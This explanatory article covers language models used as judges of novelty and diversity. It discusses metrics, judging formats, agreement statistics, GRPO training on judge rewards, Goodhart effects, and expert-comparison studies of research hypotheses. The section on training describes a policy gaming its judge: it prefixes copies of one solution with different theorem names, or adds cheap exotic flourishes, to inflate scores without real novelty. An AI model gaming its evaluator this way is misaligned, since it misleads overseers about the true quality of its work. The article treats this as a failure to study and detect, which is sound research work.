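# How reliably language models judge novelty and diversity, and what happens when they are trained on those judgements

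## What a model is asked to judge, and how its verdicts are checked

A large language model can both write text and grade it. Someone gives the model a story, a research proposal or a proof, with a prompt that states what to look for, and the model returns a score, a choice or a label. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the grading model is called the judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the method's appeal to an old trade-off between expert graders, who understand context but are slow and expensive, and automatic measures, which are quick but depend mainly on wording.

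Language models used as judges at first mostly compared chatbot answers for helpfulness. Researchers now also ask them whether an idea is new and whether a set of answers is varied. These questions are awkward for any grader because, unlike a sum, neither can be checked from one answer alone. The grader has to know what came before to judge novelty, and has to compare several answers to judge variety.

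### Novelty and diversity

Novelty is how far one item differs from a stated body of earlier work or typical answers. Diversity is how much the items in one set differ from each other. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) use the same measure of distance between two texts for both. They define diversity as the expected distance between two answers that a model gives independently to the same prompt, and novelty as the expected distance from an answer to the nearest of several reference answers. Novelty has to be measured from the nearest reference because an answer that copies one reference is not new, however far it is from the others.

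A set of outputs can score high on diversity and low on novelty, or the reverse. Suppose a prompt asks for the opening of a story set in a lighthouse, and the reference set contains openings that people and models usually produce. One writer submits four openings: a storm drives a ship onto the rocks, the keeper finds a body on the beach, a ghost climbs the stairs, and a widower lights the lamp for the last time. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, these might be 0.8 apart on average but each only 0.1 from the nearest reference, so the set is varied but contains nothing new. A second writer submits four openings in which the lamp casts darkness and ships steer by its shadow, with a different keeper's name each time. Each might be 0.8 from the nearest reference but only 0.1 from the others, because all four repeat the same new idea. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini,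 Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) notes the second pattern in research ideas, where a model can produce unusual ideas that all fall within one domain.

Neither novelty nor diversity measures quality. A page of random words differs greatly from every reference text, so careful studies score quality separately.

These definitions depend heavily on the reference body, so two papers that both report "novelty" may not have measured the same thing. Chen and colleagues use a base model's own answers as the reference, so "novel" means "unlike what the model would normally write", and a plot familiar to every reader of ghost stories could count. For scientific ideas, the natural reference is the literature. One measure that Shahhosseini and colleagues describe averages the distance between an idea and its five most similar earlier abstracts, which makes ideas in crowded fields look less new than ideas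 in sparse ones. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) calculates the average distance in meaning between the words of a text and reports the size of the gap between that average and the same average for a reference set. A text whose words are unusually close in meaning can therefore score as high as one whose words are unusually far apart.

Judging diversity also requires deciding which differences should count. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds in mathematics. Surface-level diversity is difference in wording, notation, layout or exposition, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. Approach-level diversity is difference in the underlying strategy, meaning the mathematical tools, the way the solver sets up the problem, or the viewpoint, as when one solution uses coordinates and another uses classical geometry.

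For open-ended requests, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this test, two stories with the same plot but different character names are equivalent. The usefulness test usually gives the same result as the strategy test, but a student may well benefit from a second, clearer write-up of the same proof, which the strategy test would count as a duplicate. The line is less clear in fiction than in algebra, since a narrator's voice can be what makes a story original. Any verdict on diversity depends on what the person who wrote the instructions counted as a difference.

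### The automatic measures

Several older measures can be used instead of a judge. The simplest count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Lee and colleagues compute the distance between two texts as one minus the share of n-grams they have in common (shared n-grams divided by all n-grams in either). For example, "The storm came at dusk" and its paraphrase "Dusk brought the storm" share one of six two-word runs, so their distance is 0.83. "The stranger came at dusk" describes a different event, but it shares two of six with the first sentence, so its distance is 0.67, which is smaller than the paraphrase's.

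Self-BLEU applies the same idea to a whole set. BLEU is a word-overlap score from machine translation. Self-BLEU scores each text against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means a repetitive set. Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The average distance over all pairs is a diversity score. The Vendi Score, which Shahhosseini and colleagues also cover, turns the similarities within a set into an effective number of distinct items: about 1 for three near-identical ideas, and 3 for three unrelated ones.

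N-grams can also measure novelty against a fixed collection of text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives a toy example that uses letters instead of words. If the collection contains only "hello" and "world", then one of the five letters in "lloyd" is new, as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples, and both of its four-letter runs. Any text looks newer when it is measured with longer n-grams, so a novelty figure is hard to interpret unless n is reported with it.

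These measures take little compute and produce the same result every time, but nobody can tell them what to ignore. A language model can follow plain-language instructions such as "disregard names and length", which is the main reason to use one as a judge.

### Three ways to put the question

In pointwise scoring the judge rates one item at a time:

> Rate the novelty of this story opening from 1 (stock) to 5 (unlike anything you have read). Reply with the number only.

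A prompt like this doesn't specify which existing work to compare against, so the judge has to rely on whatever it retains from its training data, which nobody can inspect. A researcher can reduce the problem by pasting related work into the prompt, but the verdict then depends on how good the search for that work was.

In pairwise comparison the judge reads two items and picks one:

> Here are two openings for the same story, A and B. Which is more novel? Reply A, B or tie.

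*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-offs between these two formats. Single scores may miss small differences, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons avoid much of this, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A comparison also yields only an order, so if both openings are stale, one still wins unless the judge calls a tie.

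Set-level judging is the format made for diversity. The judge sorts a whole set into groups that share an idea, and the number of groups is the score:

> Here are eight openings. Group those that share the same central idea, ignoring names, wording and length. List the groups by number.

Small changes to such a prompt change the count. Lee and colleagues found in early trials that a judge simply asked to group solutions by approach split them too finely, so they added a list of differences to ignore and told the judge to merge when in doubt. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Their program compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group, then adds it to the first group that matches or starts a new group if none does. Because A can resemble B and B resemble C while A and C have little in common, the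 number of groups can depend on the order in which borderline answers arrive.

### Measuring a model and rewarding one

People use these verdicts for two different purposes, measurement and reward. For measurement, the judge scores a finished model's answers and someone reports the average. For reward, the judge scores answers from a model still in training, called the policy, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to score higher. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes uses between these two, such as picking the best of several candidate answers or filtering text for later training.

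The same flaw in a judge does more harm in training than in measurement. If a judge slightly overrates long answers, using it for measurement modestly inflates the scores of long-winded models, but using it for training rewards the policy for writing at length throughout the run.

### Checking a judge against people

Researchers test a judge against human reference labels, which they collect by asking people the same question about the same items. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. This can mislead when one verdict is common. If people call 90 of 100 pairs "different", a judge that always answers "different" scores 90% without distinguishing between any of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing the result by the largest possible gain over chance,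 which gives this judge a kappa of zero.

When the judge gives scores, many studies use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the items matches the human one. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed). If people give four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and the judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9, the rank correlation is a perfect 1 while exact agreement is zero. Which measure matters depends on the task. A judge that picks the best of four stories only has to get the order right, but one that decides whether any of them is novel enough to publish must also get the level of the scores right.

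Some studies treat the verdict as a yes-or-no classification and report each kind of error separately. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs of a given kind that the judge accepts. It is especially important when the judge will supply rewards, because a policy could learn to produce the bad outputs that the judge accepts.

People disagree with each other, so no judge can match all of them, and a model's agreement with humans is usually compared with how often two humans agree. Zheng and colleagues set this pattern with votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, two humans agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, agreed with a human 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Including ties, the figures were 63% and 66%, against 33% for guessing. The votes were about general quality, so they are weak evidence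 about judging novelty, but work on novelty has adopted the same argument, that a model is "as good as a second human".

A model may agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still be some way short of flawless, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose two people each give the right verdict on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of the questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), while a flawless judge would agree with either one on 90%.

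More importantly for training, an agreement rate does not distinguish random disagreements from systematic ones. Two judges might have the same agreement rate because each disagrees with people on 15% of items. If one judge's disagreements are spread randomly, they are judge noise. If the other's all occur on items with an exotic setting, they are judge bias, which averaging more verdicts will not remove and which a policy can learn to exploit.

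### Training on a judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is trained to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For many mathematics problems, a program can supply the reward by checking the final answer. No such program exists for novelty, so a judge has to supply the reward.

The method that recurs in this field is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to improve mathematical reasoning, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) describes it as the workhorse for that purpose. With a judge in the loop, one round goes like this:

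1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. (*DeepSeekMath* used 64.)
2. The judge gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It limits the size of each step, and usually adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.
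5. The updated policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If a judge gives four story openings 2, 2, 3 and 5 for novelty, the average is 3, and the advantages are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6. The policy shifts towards the fourth opening and away from the first two. Because the method compares answers within a group, it needs less computation than proximal policy optimisation, the older procedure it replaced. That procedure trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect.

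*RePO* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. A judge that scores nearly everything 4 therefore provides almost no training signal. The division in step 3 creates a different problem, because it gives rewards of 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 5. If the extra 0.1 is random noise in the judge's scoring, it affects the policy as strongly as a real difference would.

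Diversity is also difficult to reward because it is a property of a set of answers, while GRPO needs a reward for each answer. One solution is to reward each answer for its average distance from the others. *Creative Preference Optimization* scores diversity this way with embeddings, though in a different kind of training. Lee and colleagues use a judge that looks at the whole set and groups the correct answers by approach. An answer's bonus shrinks as its group grows, and in one version each answer in a group of n gets a bonus of 1/n. In that version, if seven of eight correct solutions use algebra and one uses geometry, the geometric solution gets a bonus of 1 and each algebraic solution gets 1/7.

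Whatever the formula, the policy learns from the judge's verdict, which is only a proxy for the quality that people wanted. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward through a loophole without doing the task. It is called gaming the judge when the loophole lies in a judge. For instance, a policy that is rewarded for distinct approaches might open each copy of the same algebraic solution with the name of a different theorem. If the judge puts the copies in separate groups, the measured diversity rises without any new strategy. This can happen without any intent to deceive. The update makes any behavior the judge rewarded more likely, so a loophole that turns up once by chance in a group of answers can be enough to start the process.

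The training curve cannot show any of this, because it plots scores from the in-loop judge, which also supplies the reward. Researchers therefore have the same outputs scored by people or by a held-out judge, whose scores are never used as reward. If the in-loop score rises and the held-out score does not, the model being trained is probably gaming the in-loop judge. If both rise, the outputs may have improved, or both judges may be missing the same flaws, which is quite possible for models trained on similar text.

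## Noise, bias and the cost of comparisons: what statistics predicts

Statistics predicts a good deal about judges before anyone runs an experiment. The usual starting point is to write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true novelty + bias + noise

An idea's true novelty is the quantity the judge is meant to estimate, such as the average rating a very large group of experts would give. Bias is the part of the error that repeats when the judge rates the same idea again, and noise is the part that changes from call to call.

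Suppose an idea deserves a 3, the judge's bias is +0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging m independent calls divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of m, so it falls to 0.5 with four calls and 0.1 with a hundred. But the average settles at 3.5, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next word, removes most of the noise without any averaging, but it also leaves the bias unchanged.

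The bias can be large. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer general chatbot questions and grade all the answers from 1 to 10. The judges' habitual leniency had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on whose answers they graded, while competing models' scores often differ by less than half a point. Rotating the judges across questions cancels the differences in leniency at no extra cost. It can't remove a bias that all five judges share, because the method measures each judge only against the panel's average. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that repeated scores on cases with known answers do reveal a shared bias. For novelty, a researcher could include disguised copies of published ideas among those being judged. The spread of a judge's repeated scores on one copy would show how noisy the judge is, and the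 average score would show whether it overrates old ideas.

### Majority votes

When verdicts are choices rather than scores, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Suppose a judge picks the more novel of two ideas correctly 70% of the time, and five verdicts are independent. The majority is right if at least three are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
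- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, or about 84%. Three votes would give 78% and nine would give 90%.

Five calls to the same judge will usually improve accuracy by less than this, because some pairs are harder for it than others. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on six pairs in ten, and 40% of the time on the other four, where a bias misleads it. Its overall accuracy is still 70%. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy to 99% on the first group but lowers it to 32% on the second, because when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong more often than a single vote. Overall accuracy rises only to 72%.

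Using different judges helps if they make different mistakes. Let each of k judges have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the sum contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Equivalently, k correlated judges reduce variance as much as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. In one of Arbuzov's examples, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Their independent noise still falls to 29% of one judge's, so the panel's verdicts look much steadier but are almost as biased as a single judge's.

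*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the real panel reached 72%, no better than its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The most strongly correlated pairs came from different companies, so using models from several companies does not guarantee independence.

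Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The value of 0.39 may not apply to novelty, but the formula does, and models on a panel that judges novelty may also make the same errors if they learned from similar text.

### Why averaged human ratings raise the correlation

The same formula applies to the people against whom researchers check a judge. Let r be the correlation between two single raters. Treat each rating as a common opinion plus a personal error, and choose the scale so that a rating has variance 1. Two raters have only the common opinion in common, so its variance is r and the personal error's variance is 1 − r. The average of k raters then has variance r + (1 − r)/k. A judge that knew the common opinion exactly would correlate with that average at

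√(r / [r + (1 − r)/k]) = √(kr / [1 + (k − 1)r])

This is the ceiling for any judge that cannot predict the raters' personal errors. Arbuzov cites a pooled estimate of 0.34 for the agreement between two journal reviewers. With r = 0.34, the ceiling is 0.58 against one reviewer, 0.82 against the average of four, and 0.92 against the average of ten.

The quantity under the root is the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers. It is 0.61 for panels of three and 0.67 for four. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, and their average scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.59, slightly below both predictions.

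A fair test measures a judge and a human against the same target. A common mistake is to compare a judge's correlation with the average of several people to the correlation between two individuals. Suppose a judge correlates at 0.45 with the average of four reviewers. That is higher than the 0.34 between two humans, but a fifth reviewer would correlate with the same average at √0.34 × 0.82 = 0.48, so the judge is slightly worse than one more person.

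The reviewers' common opinion may also be wrong. If they all underrate ideas from an unfashionable field, that bias raises their agreement, and a judge with the same bias will score well.

### Calibration, and what ties throw away

A judge's scores are calibrated if the ideas it gives a 4 also average 4 in the human reference labels. Its pairwise probabilities are calibrated if people choose A in about 80% of the pairs where it puts the chance that A is more novel than B at 80%. Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting the judge's probabilities into bins and averaging the gap between the stated and actual rates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a gap of 0.12 when a judge of chatbot answers stated a probability in words, and 0.27 when the probability came from the weight the model placed on the token for its verdict.

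Calibration matters little for picking a winner, because only the order of the scores matters. *Whether or Where?* (2026) states the general rule that any relabelling that preserves this order leaves the choice of the best of N unchanged. Conversely, a judge that gives every idea the average human score is calibrated but useless for choosing.

The level does matter when someone wants to know what share of a model's ideas are novel. Suppose a judge labels 30% of them novel, and a comparison with human labels shows that it accepts 80% of novel ideas and 20% of the others. The true share q then satisfies 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.3, so q is about 17%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a bias-corrected estimate from human-labelled data, with confidence intervals.

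Relabelling scores can't separate ideas that a judge has scored the same. If a judge gives 4 both to an idea worth 4.2 and to one worth 3.8, their order is lost, and anyone using the scores has to choose between them at random. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and about 67% of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation was higher largely because the judge gave higher scores on prompts that drew good answers from every model. When the judge had to pick the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would bring over a random one.

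A judge's novelty scores could easily correlate with experts' scores across a set of ideas even if the judge cannot tell which of two ideas on the same topic is more novel. This would happen if the judge and the experts both thought that ideas about one topic were more novel than ideas about another. Training methods such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so only the ability to compare ideas on the same topic is useful for them.

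Noise can help a little with ties. If a judge gives one idea sometimes 3 and sometimes 4, and another nearly always 4, scoring each idea once will often produce a tie, but averaging ten calls for each separates them.

### From comparisons to scores

A judge that has to choose between two ideas cannot give them the same score, but someone then has to turn wins and losses into a ranking. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each idea a strength s and assumes that

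P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/d))

The constant d sets the scale. Chess uses 400, so a player 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

The Elo system uses the same formula but updates the strengths after each comparison. If E is the probability of a win for A before the comparison and S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss), the update is

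new s_A = s_A + K × (S − E)

*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to score research ideas from 0 to 5 by comparing each with published papers whose review scores are known. It sets d to 1.5 and starts with K at 0.5. An idea at 3.0 that meets a paper at 2.5 should win with probability 0.68. A win raises its score by 0.16, and a loss lowers it by 0.34, because a loss was less likely. *LigBench* also compresses scores near the ends of the scale, which barely changes these figures. Each update is a small step towards the strength that best predicts the judge's verdicts.

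In Wang and colleagues' system, K shrinks by 5% per comparison, which guarantees that the score settles, but not at the true value. When they corrupted 30% of the verdicts, the rank correlation with the true scores fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. The corruption had no consistent direction, so the test does not show that the system resists bias. They also leave novelty out of the comparisons because, they argue, it depends on the existing literature. Instead, 70% of an idea's novelty score is based on its embedding similarity to earlier papers, and 30% on a judge's pointwise score.

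Both methods assume that a single number describes each idea and that the verdict doesn't depend on which idea comes first in the prompt. They also assume that odds multiply. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C two times out of three, A must beat C four times out of five. This rules out circular preferences. A judge might prefer story A to B for its plot, B to C for its setting, and C to A for its narrator. If it always gives these verdicts, the best fit assigns all three stories the same number and predicts a 50% chance for each verdict, though each is certain. If the judge is never asked to compare C with A, A ranks first, but only because that pair is missing.

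Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles in judgements of how well chatbots followed instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on sets of three models were circular for 4% to 8% of the instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were circular for 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected if each comparison were decided by a coin toss. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences between models formed no circles. This suggests that circles distort a ranking of models, which averages over many answers, less than a ranking of single ideas.

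### What each format costs

With 100 ideas, pointwise scoring takes 100 calls. Comparing every idea with every other takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 calls. Judges often favour whichever item comes first or second, so careful researchers present each pair in both orders, which doubles the total to 9,900.

A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair. The first round pairs ideas at random, and each later round pairs ideas with similar records. With 100 ideas, seven rounds are about enough to leave one unbeaten, since each round roughly halves the number of unbeaten ideas and halving 100 seven times gives less than one.

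| Procedure for 100 ideas | Pairs | Calls | Idea texts the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pointwise score each | none | 100 | 100 |
| Every pair, both orders | 4,950 | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Seven Swiss rounds, both orders | 350 | 700 | 1,400 |

The gap widens as the number of ideas grows. For 1,000 ideas, comparing every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while ten Swiss rounds take 5,000. Xu and colleagues use a related method to add a model to an existing ranking of M models. Like a binary search, it chooses each opponent based on the results so far, and it needs only about log₂(M) opponents.

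The 350 comparisons in a seven-round Swiss tournament cannot produce a full ranking of 100 ideas. There are so many possible orders that even a flawless judge would need at least 525 yes-or-no verdicts to identify the right one. After the seven rounds, about 55 of the ideas will have three or four wins, and the results separate them only weakly. The tournament is therefore better suited to finding the best few ideas than to ordering the middle.

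Comparisons should be tested against repeated pointwise scores, since the same 700 calls would let the judge score every idea seven times. Averaging those scores would cut the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 2.6. Only experiments can settle which use of the calls is more accurate, because the answer depends on how noisy and how biased the judge is in each format.

### Picking the best of many ideas

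Scores are often used to pick one idea. Suppose they correlate at 0.35 with true novelty, a figure from the comparisons with experts in the next section. How novel would the top-scored of 100 ideas be?

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof for the case where both quantities follow normal distributions. Measure each in standard deviations from its average. True novelty can then be written as

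novelty = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where ρ is the correlation and Z is a random quantity unrelated to the score. Choosing by score tells us nothing about Z, so Z averages zero for the winner. The winner's expected novelty is therefore ρ times its expected score.

The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a perfect judge would pick an idea that far above average. This judge's pick would average about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean (0.35 × 2.5). A perfect judge choosing from just three ideas would do almost as well (0.85).

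Generating more ideas improves the result only slowly. The expected maximum is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that it never exceeds √(2 ln N). Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 would raise this judge's result from 0.9 to 1.1. The judge would need more than a trillion ideas to match a perfect judge choosing from 100. Raising its correlation to 0.5 while keeping 100 ideas would give 1.25.

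These figures are rough, because real scores are not normally distributed. The formula implies that a judge captures a share of the possible gain equal to its correlation. For Landesberg's judge that would be 27%, but the measured share was 21%. A judge can also do better than the formula predicts, if it ranks middling items badly but still recognises the best ones. Reddy M and Karmakar found a larger gap, in this direction, when language models judged computer programs. One judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, yet its picks from 32 programs were worth 74% as much as a perfect judge's. Random picks would also have provided part of that value.

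The winner's score also overstates its quality, which economists call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes this with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. The winner's real lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by the share of the score's variance that reflects real differences. With a correlation of 0.35, that share is 0.35², or 12%. In the paper's experiments, small models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the best-scoring version. The final scores exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

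### Why optimising harder favours bias

The other 88% of the winner's apparent lead is error, and it matters whether that error is noise or bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that when the parts of a score are independent and normal, selection acts on each in proportion to its variance. Suppose true novelty has variance 1, bias has variance 1 and noise has variance 6.2, which gives the correlation of 0.35. The top-scored of 100 ideas then lies on average 0.9 above the mean in novelty, 0.9 in bias and 5.4 in noise. If the researcher averages enough calls to remove the noise, the winner lies 1.8 above the mean in both novelty and bias, double its lead in each before averaging.

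In this model, choosing from more ideas raises novelty and bias together, in fixed proportion. The outcome is worse if extreme errors are more common than extreme novelty. Suppose that one idea in a thousand contains a flourish that earns full marks whatever the idea's merit, that no other idea earns full marks, and that the correlation stays at 0.35 for the rest. The winner's expected novelty is 0.5 standard deviations above average when choosing from 10 ideas and 0.8 when choosing from 100. It falls to 0.4 with 1,000 ideas and to almost zero with 10,000, because a set that large almost certainly includes an idea with the flourish.

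*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general version of this. When errors are normally distributed, pursuing a proxy does only mild harm. If large errors are common enough compared with large true values, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The proof assumes that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that the frequency of extreme errors still matters most.

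Reddy M and Karmakar observed the rise and fall in a small programming task, in which running a program gave its true score. They used a learned scorer that looked only at surface features to choose among candidate programs. The chosen program's true score rose as the number of candidates grew to about 512, then fell to 0.10 with 2,048 candidates, close to the 0.08 of a random pick. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger version of the task, the learned scorer's results levelled off instead of falling.

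Training is another reason to expect bias to matter more than noise. Over many updates, the random effects of noise largely cancel, while a bias shifts the model in the same direction every time. It is also much easier for the model to add an exotic setting, which takes only a few words, than to find a new idea. Once the model has made the easy gains in real novelty, most of the remaining ways to raise its score may exploit the bias.

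## Research ideas: do judges agree with experts?

We can calculate what follows from a given correlation between a judge's scores and true novelty, but the correlation itself has to be measured by experiment. Nobody can observe the true novelty of a research idea, so researchers compare judges with experts. The correlations they have found range from below 0.1 to 0.68, and in the largest study none exceeded 0.35.

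### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own work

For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's research puzzle, factual background and hypotheses. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. A filter discarded any background too close to the paper's hypotheses, so that it would not reveal them to the models.

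Each author received five of these model hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to be as different as possible. The author rated each from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. About 112,000 scientists received invitations, and 5,259 gave usable answers, producing 25,139 sets of ratings. The response rate was about 5%, but respondents did not differ detectably from the rest in age, productivity, citations or earlier work with AI.

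The rubric defined novelty as the extent to which a hypothesis introduces new elements beyond the background and puzzle. This is narrower than "new to science", but an expert who has seen the hypothesis elsewhere may find that hard to ignore.

Three models served as judges, with the same rubric and scale: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. Deep Research's scores agreed most with the authors' scores, but no judge's correlation with the authors exceeded 0.35 on any dimension, including novelty. The judges did best on probability. Bao and colleagues also tried showing the judge the author's own hypotheses so that it could adopt that scientist's point of view. This helped in most settings, but it did not significantly improve Deep Research's performance and made its novelty scores less accurate.

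The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. The judges rated almost every idea as acceptable and rarely used either end of the scale, while authors gave weak ideas low marks. Explicitly telling the judges to use extreme scores increased their standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

The correlation is low partly because only one author rated each hypothesis. No judge could fully predict that author's personal opinion, and a harsh author's 4 may mean the same as a lenient author's 6. These problems would limit every judge to a correlation of 0.35 only if two experts' ratings correlated at just 0.12 (0.35²), well below the 0.34 that Arbuzov cites for journal reviewers. No second expert rated these hypotheses, so the actual figure is unknown, but the judges could probably have done better.

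### Do judges favour ideas from models?

The authors rated only model hypotheses, so we can't tell from their ratings whether a judge treats human and model ideas alike. Bao and colleagues tested this separately on 5,000 puzzles. The judges saw the background and puzzle, then rated the authors' and models' hypotheses with the same rubric. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The authors' hypotheses scored 2% to 4% higher on feasibility and probability, but the difference was not significant.

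The model hypotheses may really have been more novel, so the gap in novelty is not necessarily a mistake. Human experts have shown the same preference. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write research ideas and others to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

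That result may not carry over to the preprints. Most of Si and colleagues' writers came up with their ideas specifically for the study, whereas the preprint authors had worked on theirs long enough to write a paper. Bao and colleagues also took the background for their test from the preprints' introductions. An introduction usually leads up to the paper's hypothesis, which may make the hypothesis look like the expected next step and therefore less new.

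Without expert ratings of the authors' hypotheses, we cannot tell how much of the gap is bias. But R1's gap is 1.1 points and Gemini's is 2.3, so at least one of these judges must be wrong about the size of the difference.

Expert opinion of an idea can also change once the idea has been tested. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from both groups, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. Scores for the model's ideas fell further than scores for the human ones, on both novelty and overall merit. A judge that matched the first round of reviews perfectly would have given the model's ideas the same high initial scores.

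### Choosing between two hypotheses

To remove differences in how authors use the scale, Bao and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs. Each pair was two hypotheses about the same paper that the same author had rated differently. The test was to pick the hypothesis the author had rated as more novel in each of 5,000 pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

At first, each judge scored the two hypotheses separately, and the higher score counted as its choice. Deep Research was right on 43% of the pairs, R1 on 41% and Gemini on 30%. The judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, and a tie cannot match the author's choice, so accuracy below 50% does not mean that they preferred the less novel hypothesis. For example, a judge that tied on 45% of the pairs and was right on 55% of the others would be right on about 30% overall.

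When the judges had to choose between two hypotheses without the option of a tie, accuracy on novelty rose to 61% for Deep Research, 55% for R1 and 53% for Gemini. But their choices shifted significantly when the hypotheses swapped places, or when "Is A better than B?" became the equivalent "Is B worse than A?". Bao and colleagues therefore doubt that the improvement reflects a real ability to evaluate ideas.

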